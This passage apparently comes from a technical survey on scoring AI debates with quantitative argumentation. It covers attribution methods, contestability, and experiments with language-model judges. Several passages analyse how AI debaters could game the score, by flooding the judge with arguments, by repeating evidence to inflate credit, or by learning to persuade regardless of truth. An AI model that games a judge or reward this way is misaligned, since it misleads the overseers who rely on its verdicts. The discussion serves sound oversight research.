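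Counting only the strongest argument gives an honest debater no credit for additional independent evidence, and it still leaves an incentive to flood. Extra arguments protect the claim against refutation. If the opponent refutes nine of ten equally strong supporting arguments, the tenth keeps the claim at 0.60. Extra arguments also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of mistakenly rating any argument of strength 0.2 at 0.8. With one argument, the claim's expected strength is 0.63. With ten, the judge has a 65% chance of overrating at least one, and the expected strength is about 0.80.

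An opponent who can attack relevance can answer a whole flood at once. Suppose the opponent objects to all ten remarks, with a strength of 0.8, that a bridge's appearance is no evidence about its steel. Each remark falls from 0.2 to 0.04, and the claim falls from 0.946 to 0.67 under DF-QuAD. But objections to relevance are also easy to produce. Ten of them, each of strength 0.2, would reduce a sound inspection finding from 0.8 to 0.09. If that finding were the claim's only support, the claim would fall from 0.90 to 0.54, and the honest debater would have to spend the rest of the debate answering the objections.

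## Tracing a graded verdict back to single arguments

A strength of 0.95 for the bridge claim could come from one inspection finding of strength 0.9 or from ten remarks that the bridge looks old. The number alone does not show which. A judge who wants to check the verdict and a council member who wants to contest it both need to know which arguments it depends on. A training scheme that rewards debaters for individual statements also requires a measure of how much each statement changed the score.

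An attribution gives each argument a number that measures its effect on the claim. Several methods can calculate this number, and they give different results even on the small bridge graph.

### Removal, gradient and Shapley value

DF-QuAD raises the bridge claim c from its base score of 0.5 to 0.75, so there is a change of +0.25 to explain. The simplest method is removal, which deletes an argument x and recomputes the score:

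removal effect of x = σ(c) − σ(c without x).

Without the inspection finding s, c scores 0.35, so s has an effect of +0.40. Without the paint theory a, c scores 0.90, so a has an effect of −0.15. Without the objection about photographs, b, the paint theory regains its full 0.6 and c scores 0.60, so b has an effect of +0.15. These effects add up to +0.40 instead of +0.25. The excess of 0.15 arises because removal counts b's influence twice. b reduces a's effect from −0.30 to −0.15, and the same 0.15 is counted again as b's own effect.

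The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of dividing a team's winnings, avoids this double counting. We start with c alone, add the other arguments one at a time, and note how much each changes the score. An argument's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | s | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, a, b | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| s, b, a | +0.40 | −0.15 | 0 |
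| a, s, b | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| a, b, s | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| b, s, a | +0.40 | −0.15 | 0 |
| b, a, s | +0.40 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Average | +0.40 | −0.225 | +0.075 |

Each row adds up to +0.25, so the averages do too. The objection b changes nothing if it comes before a, the theory it attacks, which happens in half the orders. Its average is therefore half of the 0.15, and the other half makes a's average less negative.

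The gradient is the change in c's score per unit of change in an argument's base score, for a very small change. Raising s by 0.01 raises the net support by 0.01 and c by 0.005, so the gradient for s is 0.50. Raising a's base score by 0.01 lowers c by only 0.0025, because b halves a's strength, so the gradient for a is −0.25. Raising b by 0.01 lowers a's strength by 0.006, which raises c by 0.003, so the gradient for b is 0.30.

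The measures all rank s first, but if a council had time to check one more argument, its choice would depend on the measure it used. The gradient ranks b second, the Shapley value ranks a second, and removal ranks a and b equally.

An argument can have a large gradient and still contribute little to the verdict. *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks (Technical Report)* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2023) applies gradients to a system that rates films from reviews. For the film *The Post*, the argument that the writing was poor has the largest gradient in size, −0.21. But its base score is only 0.02, and setting that score to 0 would raise the film's rating by 0.004. The argument about the acting has a smaller gradient, 0.176, but a base score of 0.16, and setting that score to 0 would lower the rating by 0.028.

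Multiplying the gradient by the base score corrects for this. In the bridge example, the products are 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 for s, −0.25 × 0.6 = −0.15 for a and 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 for b, which match the removal effects. Yin and colleagues call this match completeness, and state that the product equals the effect of setting the base score to 0 whenever only one path of arrows leads from the argument to the claim.

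The statement needs an exception. If the bridge claim has a base score of 0.05, DF-QuAD gives it a final score of 0.525. The gradient for s is then 0.95, and multiplying it by the score of s gives 0.76, which is more than the claim's whole score. Setting s to 0 lowers the claim's score by only 0.49, to 0.035. This is because net support becomes negative as s falls, and DF-QuAD then changes the score by 0.05 per unit of net support instead of 0.95. Completeness holds in the original bridge example because the two rates are equal at a base score of 0.5.

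### Principles that clash

Researchers compare attribution methods by the rules they satisfy, as they do with semantics. In *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024) test four methods (removal, a variant of removal, gradient and Shapley value) under five semantics on graphs without loops. The table gives their results for DF-QuAD.

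| Principle | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument with no path to the claim gets 0. | yes | yes | yes |
| If the claim's score has moved, some argument gets a number other than 0. | no | no | yes |
| The numbers add up to the change in the claim's score. | no | no | yes |
| The sign shows which way the score would move if the argument were deleted. | yes | no | no |
| A positive or negative sign shows how a slightly higher base score would move the claim. | no | yes | no |

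Two attackers of strength 1 are enough to produce several of these failures. Under DF-QuAD, they lower a claim from 0.5 to 0. Deleting either one changes nothing, because the other still has the maximum effect, so both attackers get a removal score of 0 and a gradient of 0. A judge who relied on either measure would conclude that no argument was responsible for the claim's loss of strength. The Shapley value gives each attacker −0.25, which explains the loss but wrongly suggests that deleting one attacker would help the claim.

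The last two rows of the table can also conflict with each other, in which case no attribution can satisfy both. One of Kampik and colleagues' graphs has the following shape. Suppose a single survey supports three arguments about the bridge, one for replacing it and two against. The three have base scores of 0, so each gets exactly the survey's strength, x. DF-QuAD then gives the claim

0.5 − 0.5x(1 − x).

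If x is 0.7, the claim scores 0.395. Deleting the survey would return the score to 0.5, so the survey hurts the claim. But trusting the survey slightly more would raise the score, with a gradient of +0.2. This happens because the combined attack from the two attackers grows fastest while x is small and levels off as x approaches 1, while the support from the single supporter keeps rising. A single positive or negative number therefore cannot show both that the survey lowers the claim's score and that a more reliable survey would raise it.

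This conflict can arise only when an argument reaches the claim by several paths. If every statement in a debate answers one earlier statement, each argument has a single path to the claim, and the number of attacks on that path determines whether the argument can help or harm the claim. Merging repeated evidence into one argument helps prevent double counting, but it makes the attribution harder to interpret because the merged argument can reach the claim by several paths.

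The variant of removal deletes every arrow into an argument before measuring the effect of deleting the argument itself, so the score excludes what other arguments did to it. The paint theory then gets −0.30, its effect before anyone mentioned the photographs. Together with +0.40 for s and +0.15 for b, this happens to add up to +0.25, but Kampik and colleagues show that the scores need not add up this way.

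*Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2025) extends this variant of removal to sets of arguments, in graphs that contain only attacks, and compares it with a measure based on Shapley values. The Shapley-based measure divides each argument's loss of strength among its direct attackers, then multiplies the shares along each path to the claim, with a minus sign if the path has an odd number of attacks. Under the h-categoriser and two other semantics, the Shapley-based measure satisfies all nine of the paper's principles, while the removal variant violates one, balanced impact.

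Balanced impact requires the effect of a set of arguments to equal the sum of its members' effects. This makes a debate easy to summarise, but Al Anaissy and colleagues note that it rules out accrual, in which arguments have an effect together that none has alone. The perfect record also reflects the choice of the nine principles, none of which requires a number to predict what would happen if someone deleted an argument.

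None of them requires the numbers to add up to the actual change, either. If b attacks a, a attacks c, and there are no other attacks, the h-categoriser lowers c from 1 to 0.67. The Shapley-based measure gives −0.33 to a and +0.17 to b, which total −0.17, although a and b together lower c by 0.33. Al Anaissy and colleagues suggest rescaling the numbers to match the actual change. Here that would double both numbers and give a −0.67, a larger reduction than a causes in c even when nothing attacks a.

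### What would change the verdict

Someone who disagrees with a score may care more about what would change it than about where it came from. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* formalises how to find such changes. The user chooses an order of final strengths, such as "accept the loan application" above "reject it", and a set of mutable arguments, whose base scores may change. A strength change explanation is a list of new base scores that produces the chosen order. The best explanation has the smallest total change.

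The method compares arguments with one another, but it can also compare an argument with a threshold if we add an argument that has no arrows and whose base score is the threshold. Suppose the council sets money aside only if c scores above 0.6, and an opponent wants to know what would lower c's score to 0.6.

| Base scores that may change | Smallest change that brings c down to 0.6 | Total change |
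|---|---|---|
| s, a and b | s from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.30 |
| a and b | a from 0.6 to 0.77, b from 0.5 to 0.23 | 0.45 |
| b | b from 0.5 to 0 | 0.50 |
| a | none, since c still scores 0.65 with a at 1 | – |

The last row shows the opponent that more evidence for the paint theory cannot win the dispute while the objection about photographs keeps its strength, which no attribution shows. In larger graphs, a program has to search for a suitable change. The researchers' heuristic search often found one in small layered graphs, but it gives no general guarantee, and a failed search does not always mean that no change would work.

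A small change to a number may still be unreasonable. Lowering s to 0.5 is the smallest total change, but the council may have the inspectors' signed measurements and no reason to doubt them, while b rests on someone's memory of how the assessors worked. A debater could also use the same list to choose which base score to attack, whether or not that score was wrong.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, ask for a guarantee that corrections move the verdict in the right direction. In their system, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives them base scores, and DF-QuAD computes the verdict. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. In the bridge example, s and b are pro and a is con.

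A semantics has base score contestability if raising a pro argument's base score never lowers the claim's strength and raising a con argument's base score never increases it. It has argument relation contestability if adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength and adding a con argument never increases it. Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has both properties. In one of their examples, the system wrongly labels a claim false because of an attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. When a user spots a fallacy in that argument and lowers its base score to 0.5, the verdict changes to true.

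"Never lowers" is a weak guarantee, because a correction may still have no effect. If two attackers of strength 1 have reduced a claim to 0 and a user shows that one of them is worthless, the claim stays at 0 under DF-QuAD. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of both properties, and the same correction would raise the claim from 0.10 to 0.25. The proofs also assume that each argument has only one path to the claim. The survey in the earlier example is neither pro nor con, so a user who corrected its base score could not be sure which way the verdict would move.

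Neither property concerns whether a correction is right. A user who lowers a sound attacking argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 because they dislike its conclusion has the same effect as one who makes that change after finding a fallacy. Contestability lets people correct a system's mistakes, but someone still has to judge whether the corrections are right.

### Influence of speakers

Observers often want to know which speaker decided a debate. In *Assessing the Impact of Agents in Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Himeur, Yun and colleagues record which speaker made each argument. They take the absolute value of each argument's removal effect and combine these values for each speaker. They suggest that this could expose mischievous speakers or help train students to argue.

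Himeur and colleagues give the example of a smart home in which three systems discuss whether to turn on the heater. A temperature sensor reports an undesirable indoor temperature of 18 degrees. A general knowledge system replies that low temperatures are fine at night, adds that the residents are asleep, and questions the reading. A preference system points out that John, a resident, is sensitive to cold and has set the temperature to 18 degrees before. With the paper's base scores, DF-QuAD raises the strength of "turn on the heater" from 0.5 to 0.59. The table shows three ways to measure each system's influence.

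| | Sum of removal effects | Largest removal effect | Effect of removing all its arguments at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| General knowledge | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Preferences | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

General knowledge ranks as most influential in the sum column, but the sensor ranks first in the other two. General knowledge scores higher on the sum because one of its arguments supports another. Deleting either argument removes the supporter's effect, so the sum counts that effect twice.

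Himeur and colleagues test five ways of combining the effects against five principles. The sum, the maximum and a kind of product satisfy all five, so the principles do not determine which system was the most influential. The average and the median violate two of them. Under an average, for example, a speaker who adds an irrelevant remark appears less influential, even though nothing else in the debate has changed.

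The choice of semantics can also change which speaker is the most influential. In another of their graphs, one speaker's argument has a base score of 0.1 and a supporter of strength 0.99. Under DF-QuAD, the argument's strength rises to 0.991 and that speaker is the most influential, with a sum of 0.95 against 0.12 for the next speaker. Under the Euler-based semantics, its strength rises only to 0.22 and a different speaker is the most influential.

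Ignoring the sign would make influence a poor basis for rewards. A debater who raised the paint theory and then mentioned the photographs would earn 0.15 for each, a total of 0.30, even though the exchange lowers the bridge claim by 0.15. Al Anaissy and colleagues keep the sign in their example, a city council debate on whether diesel cars should stay in the centre. Under the h-categoriser, their variant of removal gives −0.50 to the councillor who cites pollution and climate change, +0.25 to the one who defends artisans and warns against spending, and −0.08 to the one who offers subsidies and charging stations. They also group the arguments by the value behind them, such as social fairness, so the council can see which concerns affected the result.

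### Large graphs and duplicate arguments

The removal method recalculates the claim's score once for each argument. Yin and colleagues show that the gradients can be computed in time proportional to the number of arguments. The exact Shapley value requires the claim's score for every set of the other arguments, which is 8 sets in the bridge example but over a billion with 30 other arguments.

Sampling makes the computation manageable. In the bridge example, b's effect is 0.15 in half the orders and 0 in the rest, so the average over 1,000 random orders would typically be within about 0.002 of the true value. Al Anaissy and colleagues argue that their measure takes less computation because it considers only sets of direct attackers. This helps most when each argument has few attackers.

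Duplicates are a harder problem because they change what the right answer is. Without the paint theory, the inspection finding raises the bridge claim from 0.5 to 0.9 and gets a score of +0.40 under any method that deletes arguments. If a consultant then repeats the finding and the graph includes this as a second supporter of strength 0.8, the claim rises to 0.98. The Shapley value gives the inspectors and the consultant +0.24 each, so the consultant gets credit for the inspectors' work. Removal gives each of them only +0.08, because the other report alone would still raise the claim to 0.9.

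When many arguments are duplicates, measuring each one's importance by removing it makes them all look unimportant. Kampik and colleagues consider a claim with a base score of 0.5 and ten supporters of strength 1 under quadratic energy. Together the supporters raise the claim to 0.995, but deleting any one of them lowers it by only about 0.001. Each supporter's Shapley value is about 0.05. A judge who used removal to decide which arguments to check would conclude that none were worth checking.

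These differences matter if the numbers determine a debater's reward. If the reward were the sum of its Shapley values, a debater would earn 0.48 instead of 0.40 by repeating its own finding, which would encourage flooding. A reward based on removal would drop to 0.16 for the same repetition. But it would drop just as far for a debater who found a second, independent inspector, so that debater would do better to withhold the second report.

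*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) partly solves this problem by measuring the effect of whole sets of arguments. Deleting both reports together lowers the claim's strength by 0.48, which shows that the pair matters. The paper also defines a version of the Shapley value that divides credit among groups of arguments. Suppose an independent engineer adds a third report of strength 0.8. Ordinary Shapley values give each of the three reports 0.165. If the original and its copy form one group, that group gets 0.288 and the engineer's report gets 0.208.

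Someone must already know which report is the copy, and even then the engineer's share of the credit is too small. The group still gets more because DF-QuAD counted the copy as new evidence when it computed the score, and dividing the credit differently does not change that score.

### A faithful account of a wrong score

An attribution can expose a bad reason behind a verdict. Yin and colleagues apply their attribution method to a system that detects rumours from the replies to a social media post. In one example, the post reports that up to 20 people are being held hostage in a Sydney café. The post and all seven replies have base scores of 0.5, and DF-QuAD gives the post a final strength of 0.594, so the system classifies it as true. The reply "yeah terrible" has the largest positive gradient, 0.375. Setting its base score to 0 would lower the post's strength to 0.406 and change the verdict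 to "rumour". The verdict was correct, because the siege was real, but it depended on an expression of sympathy that is hardly evidence for the post.

Errors in the formula are harder to find by tracing a score back to single arguments. DF-QuAD raises the bridge claim from a base score of 0.05 to 0.525, whereas Bayes's rule gives 0.14. The Shapley values under DF-QuAD are about +0.58 for the inspection finding, −0.20 for the paint theory and +0.10 for the photographs. They account for the whole rise but don't show that it is too large. A council that checked all three arguments and found them sound would have more confidence in the score, even though it is nearly four times as high as it should be.

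Freedman and colleagues describe their system's explanations as faithful because the arguments and base scores fully determine the verdict. This is an advantage over a language model's written reasoning, which may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. But the explanations are faithful only about the step from the graph to the score. If a language model assigned the inspection finding its base score of 0.8, an attribution can show the council that the finding added 0.40 to the claim's score, but not why the model assigned 0.8 instead of 0.5. A base score of 0.5 would have brought the claim down to the council's threshold.

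## How computed strengths compare with human and model judgement

Anyone who scores a real debate with a QBAF needs a source for the base scores. Experiments with language models show how much the verdict depends on those scores, and how well the computed strengths agree with the truth, a formula's ranking or people's changes of mind.

### Where base scores come from

Many recent systems ask a language model to rate each argument, instead of giving every argument the same score or using votes. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) uses this method because Zhou and colleagues found in 2025 that it works better than more complex methods.

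Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, adjust the model's answer by how predictable the argument's wording is. Their system extracts arguments from the text of a debate and measures how probable the model finds each argument's words, given the text before them. It rescales the results so that the least predictable argument in the debate gets 0 and the most predictable gets 1. If an argument's predictability is p, its base score is

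the model's rating × (1 + p − the average p in the debate),

with any result above 1 cut to 1. Suppose the model rates two arguments at 0.6, and the average p is 0.5. If one has a p of 0.9 and the other 0.1, their base scores are 0.84 and 0.36.

Predictable wording is a doubtful sign of a good argument. "Cracks in a bridge are dangerous" is easier to predict than a statement giving the location and width of a particular crack, but the specific statement is better evidence. The rescaling also makes every base score depend on the rest of the debate, so one very odd remark can change the scores of unrelated arguments. Alfano and colleagues tried the method on ten short debates they wrote themselves and report "a more meaningful distribution" of strengths than with ratings alone. This is weaker evidence for the method than showing that sound arguments get higher scores.

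Their system also gives each arrow a weight, which QBAFs usually lack. The weight is the model's probability that one argument attacks (or supports) the other, minus the combined probability of the alternatives. If the model assigns a 75% probability to an attack, the weight is 0.5. The weight measures how likely the model rates the attack to exist, not how much the attack weakens its target. For example, the model could assign a 99% probability that the objection about photographs attacks the paint theory. That attack would have a weight of 0.98, even though the objection is weak.

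### Asking people for final strengths

People also find base scores hard to state. Oren and Yun (2025), in *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation*, explain that people struggle to name an exact value and confuse an argument's strength before its attackers are counted with its strength afterwards. Their method therefore asks people for a range of final strengths for each argument and works backwards to possible base scores.

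The calculation is simple for the weighted h-categoriser, which covers graphs with only attacks and divides an argument's base score by 1 plus the sum of its attackers' strengths. Working backwards,

base score = final strength × (1 + the sum of the attackers' final strengths).

If the council puts the objection about photographs at 0.5 and the paint theory at 0.4, the paint theory's base score must be 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. If it puts the objection at 0.8 or more and the paint theory at 0.7 or more, the base score would have to be at least 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26, which is impossible because base scores cannot exceed 1. Oren and Yun call such ranges irrational. Their program then finds a way to lower the bottom ends of the ranges, with a low total penalty, until some set of base scores fits. The user can set a higher penalty for changing some arguments than others.

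Whether an answer is irrational depends on the semantics. Suppose two attackers each have a strength of 0.8. Under the weighted h-categoriser, their target can have a strength of at most 1/2.6, or about 0.38. If only the strongest attacker counts, the limit is 1/1.8, or about 0.56. An answer of 0.5 for the target is therefore irrational under the first rule but rational under the second, so correcting it may only replace a sensible judgement with the formula's output. Oren and Yun suggest studying how people reason by finding the semantics that makes their answers least irrational. So far they have tested the program on random graphs of 4 to 14 arguments, without human participants.

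### Sorting true claims from false ones

Freedman and colleagues tested whether an argument graph helps a language model judge claims. The model writes and rates one argument supporting each claim and one attacking it. In a deeper version, it does the same for each of these two arguments. The claim also has a base score, which is either fixed at 0.5 or rated by the model. DF-QuAD combines the ratings and the base score into a final strength, and the system classifies the claim as true if that strength is above 0.5.

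Each of the three test sets has 500 claims adapted from existing question sets, half of them true. TruthfulClaim tests common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. Seven models from 2023 and 2024 judged all three sets. For comparison, the same models answered a direct question, stated their confidence in the claim as a percentage, or reasoned step by step before answering. The table gives the seven models' average accuracy, with the shallower version of the graph.

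| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Stated confidence in the claim | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Argument graph, claim's base score fixed at 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Argument graph, claim's base score from the model | 74% | 66% | 58% |

The graph does about as well as a plain question, provided that the model also rates the claim. But that rating seems to do most of the work. A model's stated confidence, with no arguments at all, is right in 72%, 65% and 59% of cases, and adding an argument on each side changes these figures by about one point. When the claim starts at 0.5, so that only the arguments count, accuracy is four to six points lower than with stated confidence. (The comparison is not exact, because the prompts for the two kinds of confidence differ.)

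Their opening example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, shows the same thing. The supporting argument has a base score of 0.85, the attacking argument has 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the claim must have started at about 0.7, so the arguments moved it by only about 0.05.

The version with a fixed base score is also a weak test of DF-QuAD. With one supporter and one attacker, the claim's final strength is above 0.5 exactly when the supporter is rated higher, and every semantics that obeys balance would give the same verdicts. The experiment therefore tests whether models rate arguments for true claims higher than arguments for false ones, which they do only moderately well.

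Some version of the graph had the highest accuracy in 6 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, and a plain method had the highest in the other 16. The largest gain was for Mixtral on TruthfulClaim, from 77% to 81%. With 500 claims, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about two points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o, a larger model tested only on MedClaim, was right 85% of the time when asked directly. With a graph, it reached 83% when it rated the claim and at most 76% when the claim was given a starting score of 0.5.

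Freedman and colleagues conclude that the graphs make verdicts explainable without much loss of accuracy. The results support this, but they give little reason to think that writing out the arguments makes a verdict more accurate. One model wrote both sides, with no opponent trying to win, so the test doesn't show whether the score would be as reliable in a real debate.

### Treatment advice from newer models

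Dejl and colleagues adapted the method to two newer open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. The task was to score nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, for 360 invented patients. An oncologist helped write the rules that labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. All the methods used the same clinical guidelines.

One method builds a new graph for every patient and treatment. Another, ArgEval, builds one general graph for each treatment and then, for each patient, deletes the arguments that do not apply. The table shows how often each method's scores matched the labels, with ranges for methods that had several versions.

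| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores each treatment directly | 88% | 86% |
| New graph for each patient | 84–87% | 82–86% |
| General graph for each treatment | 44–85% | 63–88% |

Most of the wide range in the last row comes from the base score of the claim that the treatment is suitable. Letting the model set this score instead of fixing it at 0.5 lowered the match rate in all eight comparisons, by up to 32 percentage points. Dejl and colleagues explain that a treatment can deserve a high score in general and still be wrong for a particular patient. In the claim-verification experiment, where the model's rating helped, the model rated the same claim it had to judge, but here it rated the treatment before receiving the patient's details.

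The matching rule may also favour a base score of 0.5. A label of "recommended" matches any score from 0.5 to 1, "not recommended" matches any score from 0 to 0.5, and "maybe" matches 0.25 to 0.75. If the end points count, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match all 3,240 labels. In ArgEval, a treatment that starts at 0.5 and has no applicable arguments stays at 0.5, so it would match any label.

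A second measure avoids this problem by checking whether the recommended treatments come first, with 1 for a perfect order. The models' direct scores reached 0.958 and 0.953 on this measure, and the graphs built for each patient reached between 0.963 and 0.982. These graphs ordered the treatments slightly better than the plain models but matched slightly fewer labels. This fits the view that computed strengths are more useful for ranking options than as absolute numbers, though the improvement is small and the graphs required three to five times as much generated text.

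### Agreement with a formula

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues tested whether language models rank arguments as QuAD does. They took debates that researchers had already drawn as graphs, removed the arrows, and gave the models only the arguments, numbered in their original order. One set contained the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, and the other contained 19 debates from DebatePedia, an online encyclopedia of pro and con arguments. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024.

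The researchers measured agreement by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With a simple instruction, the average correlation was 0.11 on both sets. With three worked examples that traced the attacks and supports step by step, it rose to 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on *Twelve Angry Men*. Agreement was lower on longer debates. Even with the best prompt, the correlation was 0.33 for the act with 39 arguments and 0.28 for the act with 33, compared with 0.43 for the act with 11.

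The models' results also depended on the order of the arguments. With the best prompt, Llama 3's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on *Twelve Angry Men* when the researchers rearranged the arguments without changing the underlying graph. QuAD's ranking doesn't change, because it uses only the graph's arrows.

Part of the difficulty was reconstructing the graph. Given three worked examples, the models predicted arrows with an F1 score of 0.71 on DebatePedia and 0.56 on *Twelve Angry Men*. F1 combines the share of predicted arrows that are right with the share of real arrows found, and a perfect score is 1. The prompts that gave the best graphs also tended to give the best rankings. A model's ranking may therefore differ from QuAD's because the model got the arrows wrong, even if it weighs arguments in a similar way.

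The correlation measures agreement with QuAD, not with the truth. The datasets had no base scores, so Sanayei and colleagues set them all to 0.5. Every argument without attackers or supporters therefore keeps a strength of exactly 0.5, whether it is good or foolish. A model that ranks the good ones higher does not improve its correlation by doing so, so a low correlation could partly reflect better judgement than the formula's.

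They use QuAD as a standard on the grounds that people's judgements follow its principles, citing Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic's *Graphical representation enhances human compliance with principles for graded argumentation semantics* (2022). As the title indicates, people comply more when they see a debate as a graph. This suggests that the principles describe people's reasoning better when someone has already settled which arguments attack which. In Polberg and Hunter's experiment on flu vaccines, many participants did not recognise the intended attacks, so agreement on a prepared graph may not carry over to a debate in ordinary language.

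### Agreement between model judges

A scoring method is hard to trust if changing the judge changes the result. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such disagreement in *GRASP*. They had language models write arguments on 50 motions from public debates, and six other models ranked the arguments in each debate. When judges ranked a whole debate at once, two judges agreed on the order of a pair of arguments about two-thirds of the time, compared with half expected by chance.

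In the alternative method, each judge only scores how strongly one argument attacks another, for every ordered pair. A formula then ranks the arguments. Each argument's strength s is

s = (1 + 0.6 × total defence) / (1 + total attack).

The total attack is the sum of the attackers' strengths, each multiplied by the score of its attack. The total defence is the same sum for the arguments that attack those attackers. Without the defence term, the formula would be a version of the h-categoriser with weighted attacks. With the formula, two judges agreed on the order of a pair about 81% of the time. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, rose from 0.31–0.34 to about 0.62.

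For example, when ranking directly, five of the judges placed one argument for requiring warrants for police searches between 5th and 20th. Under the formula, five of the six judges ranked it first and the other ranked it second.

The formula may account for only part of the improvement. In a debate with 40 arguments, a judge scores 1,560 ordered pairs, and combining so many scores averages out much of the noise in each. The comparison with a single direct ranking can't separate this effect from the formula's. Agreement on the top arguments also remained modest. Two judges' top three arguments overlapped by about 50%, up from about 40%, and these arguments may matter most to a verdict.

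Judges can also agree and be wrong, especially if they share the same biases. Misra and colleagues report that their scores do not correlate with people's ratings of how convincing arguments are. They see this as a sign that the method instead measures how well an argument withstands the attacks in the graph. That is possible, since a persuasive argument can have a fatal flaw, but a score that measured nothing useful would also fail to correlate with the ratings. They acknowledge that they have little human validation of the quality they want to measure.

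### Predicting changes of mind

*Have You Been Convinced?* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) compared computed strengths with people's own reports of whether they had changed their minds. On the forum ChangeMyView, people who post an opinion can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The study used 384 discussions, 202 of which ended with a delta. Language models divided the text into short statements, labelled attacks and supports between them, and identified the opinion under discussion.

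The researchers set base scores in four ways: 1 for every statement, a rating of how relevant each statement was to the opinion, a measure of how central it was in the graph, and a mixture of the last two. A gradual semantics then computed the final strengths. Each attack counted three times as much as a support because supports were far more common. If the opinion's strength changed by at least 0.3, the system predicted that the person who held the opinion had changed their mind.

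| Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All base scores 1 | 55% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Majority vote over the four kinds of base score | 50% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Logistic regression on four counts and ratios from the graph | 54% | 0.56 | 0.59 |

AUC is the chance that a discussion with a delta gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper's summary reports an F1 of 0.57 and an AUC of 0.56, but these come from two different versions of the system. The AUC's 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.62. A system that always predicted a change of mind would have an F1 of 0.69, since 202 of the 384 discussions ended with one.

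More careful base scores did not help. The three alternatives to a uniform score had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.51. The prediction rule may explain this, because the formula in the paper counts a change in either direction. An opinion that starts at 1 can only fall, but one that starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.9 because many statements support it would count as a changed mind.

Even with uniform base scores, the gradual semantics does little beyond checking whether support outweighs attack. Under the paper's settings, an opinion that starts at 1 falls to about 0.62 if its attackers and supporters balance, which is enough for the system to predict a change of mind. It predicts no change only if net support exceeds about 0.07. This helps explain why a regression on a few simple counts does about as well.

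Bhargava and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. In many discussions, supporting statements outweigh the attacks even when the attacks count triple, and attacks at the end of long chains lose most of their effect before they reach the opinion. They also note that two language models did worse when asked directly, with F1 scores of at most 0.27. But those models' AUCs were also close to 0.5, and their F1 scores were low mainly because they rarely predicted a change of mind.

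A system could predict deltas well and still judge debates badly, because a delta records only that someone was persuaded, and people can be persuaded of false claims. AI debaters trained on a score that tracked persuasion perfectly would learn to persuade, whether or not their claims were true.

### Whether a strength of 0.75 comes true three times in four

For uncertain claims like the bridge's, a judge needs calibrated numbers. The accuracy figures for true and false claims do not measure calibration, because they count a strength of 0.51 and one of 0.99 as the same verdict. A direct check would group claims by their final strength and compare each group's average strength with the share of its claims that turned out true. Estimating a share near 75% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take nearly 300 resolved claims in that group alone.

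When one model supplies all the arguments and scores, the computed strengths may be too extreme because the calculation can count the same knowledge twice. Suppose that claims a model rates at 0.70 are true 70% of the time. For one such claim, the model writes a supporter that it rates at 0.9 and an attacker that it rates at 0.4. DF-QuAD raises the claim's strength to 0.85. But if the model drew on the same knowledge for its original 0.70, the claim is still only 70% likely to be true, and the expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to about 0.23.

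Correcting the scores by past outcomes works only while debates stay the same. Once debaters train to raise the final strength, they will look for arguments that raise it whether or not the claim is true. A strength of 0.85 may then correspond to a smaller share of claims being true than before, and researchers would have to redo the correction with new claims whose outcomes are known.

Forecasting questions can be checked against what later happens, and Gorur and colleagues (2025) have adapted argumentative language models to forecasting. None of the experiments above trained opposing debaters to change a computed strength. Doing so on forecasting questions would be a more direct test. Guan and Hou did train a prover and an estimator that stated probabilities, but neither learned much.

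In such a test, two models would debate questions whose answers nobody yet knows, and a separate judge would set the base scores. Training would reward each debater for moving the claim's final strength towards the side it argues. Once the answers were known, researchers would compare the Brier scores of the final strengths before and after training, to see whether training had made them less reliable. They would also compare the final strengths with the probabilities the judge gives after reading the same transcripts. If the strengths were no more accurate than those probabilities, the formula would make the verdicts easier to trace without improving them.
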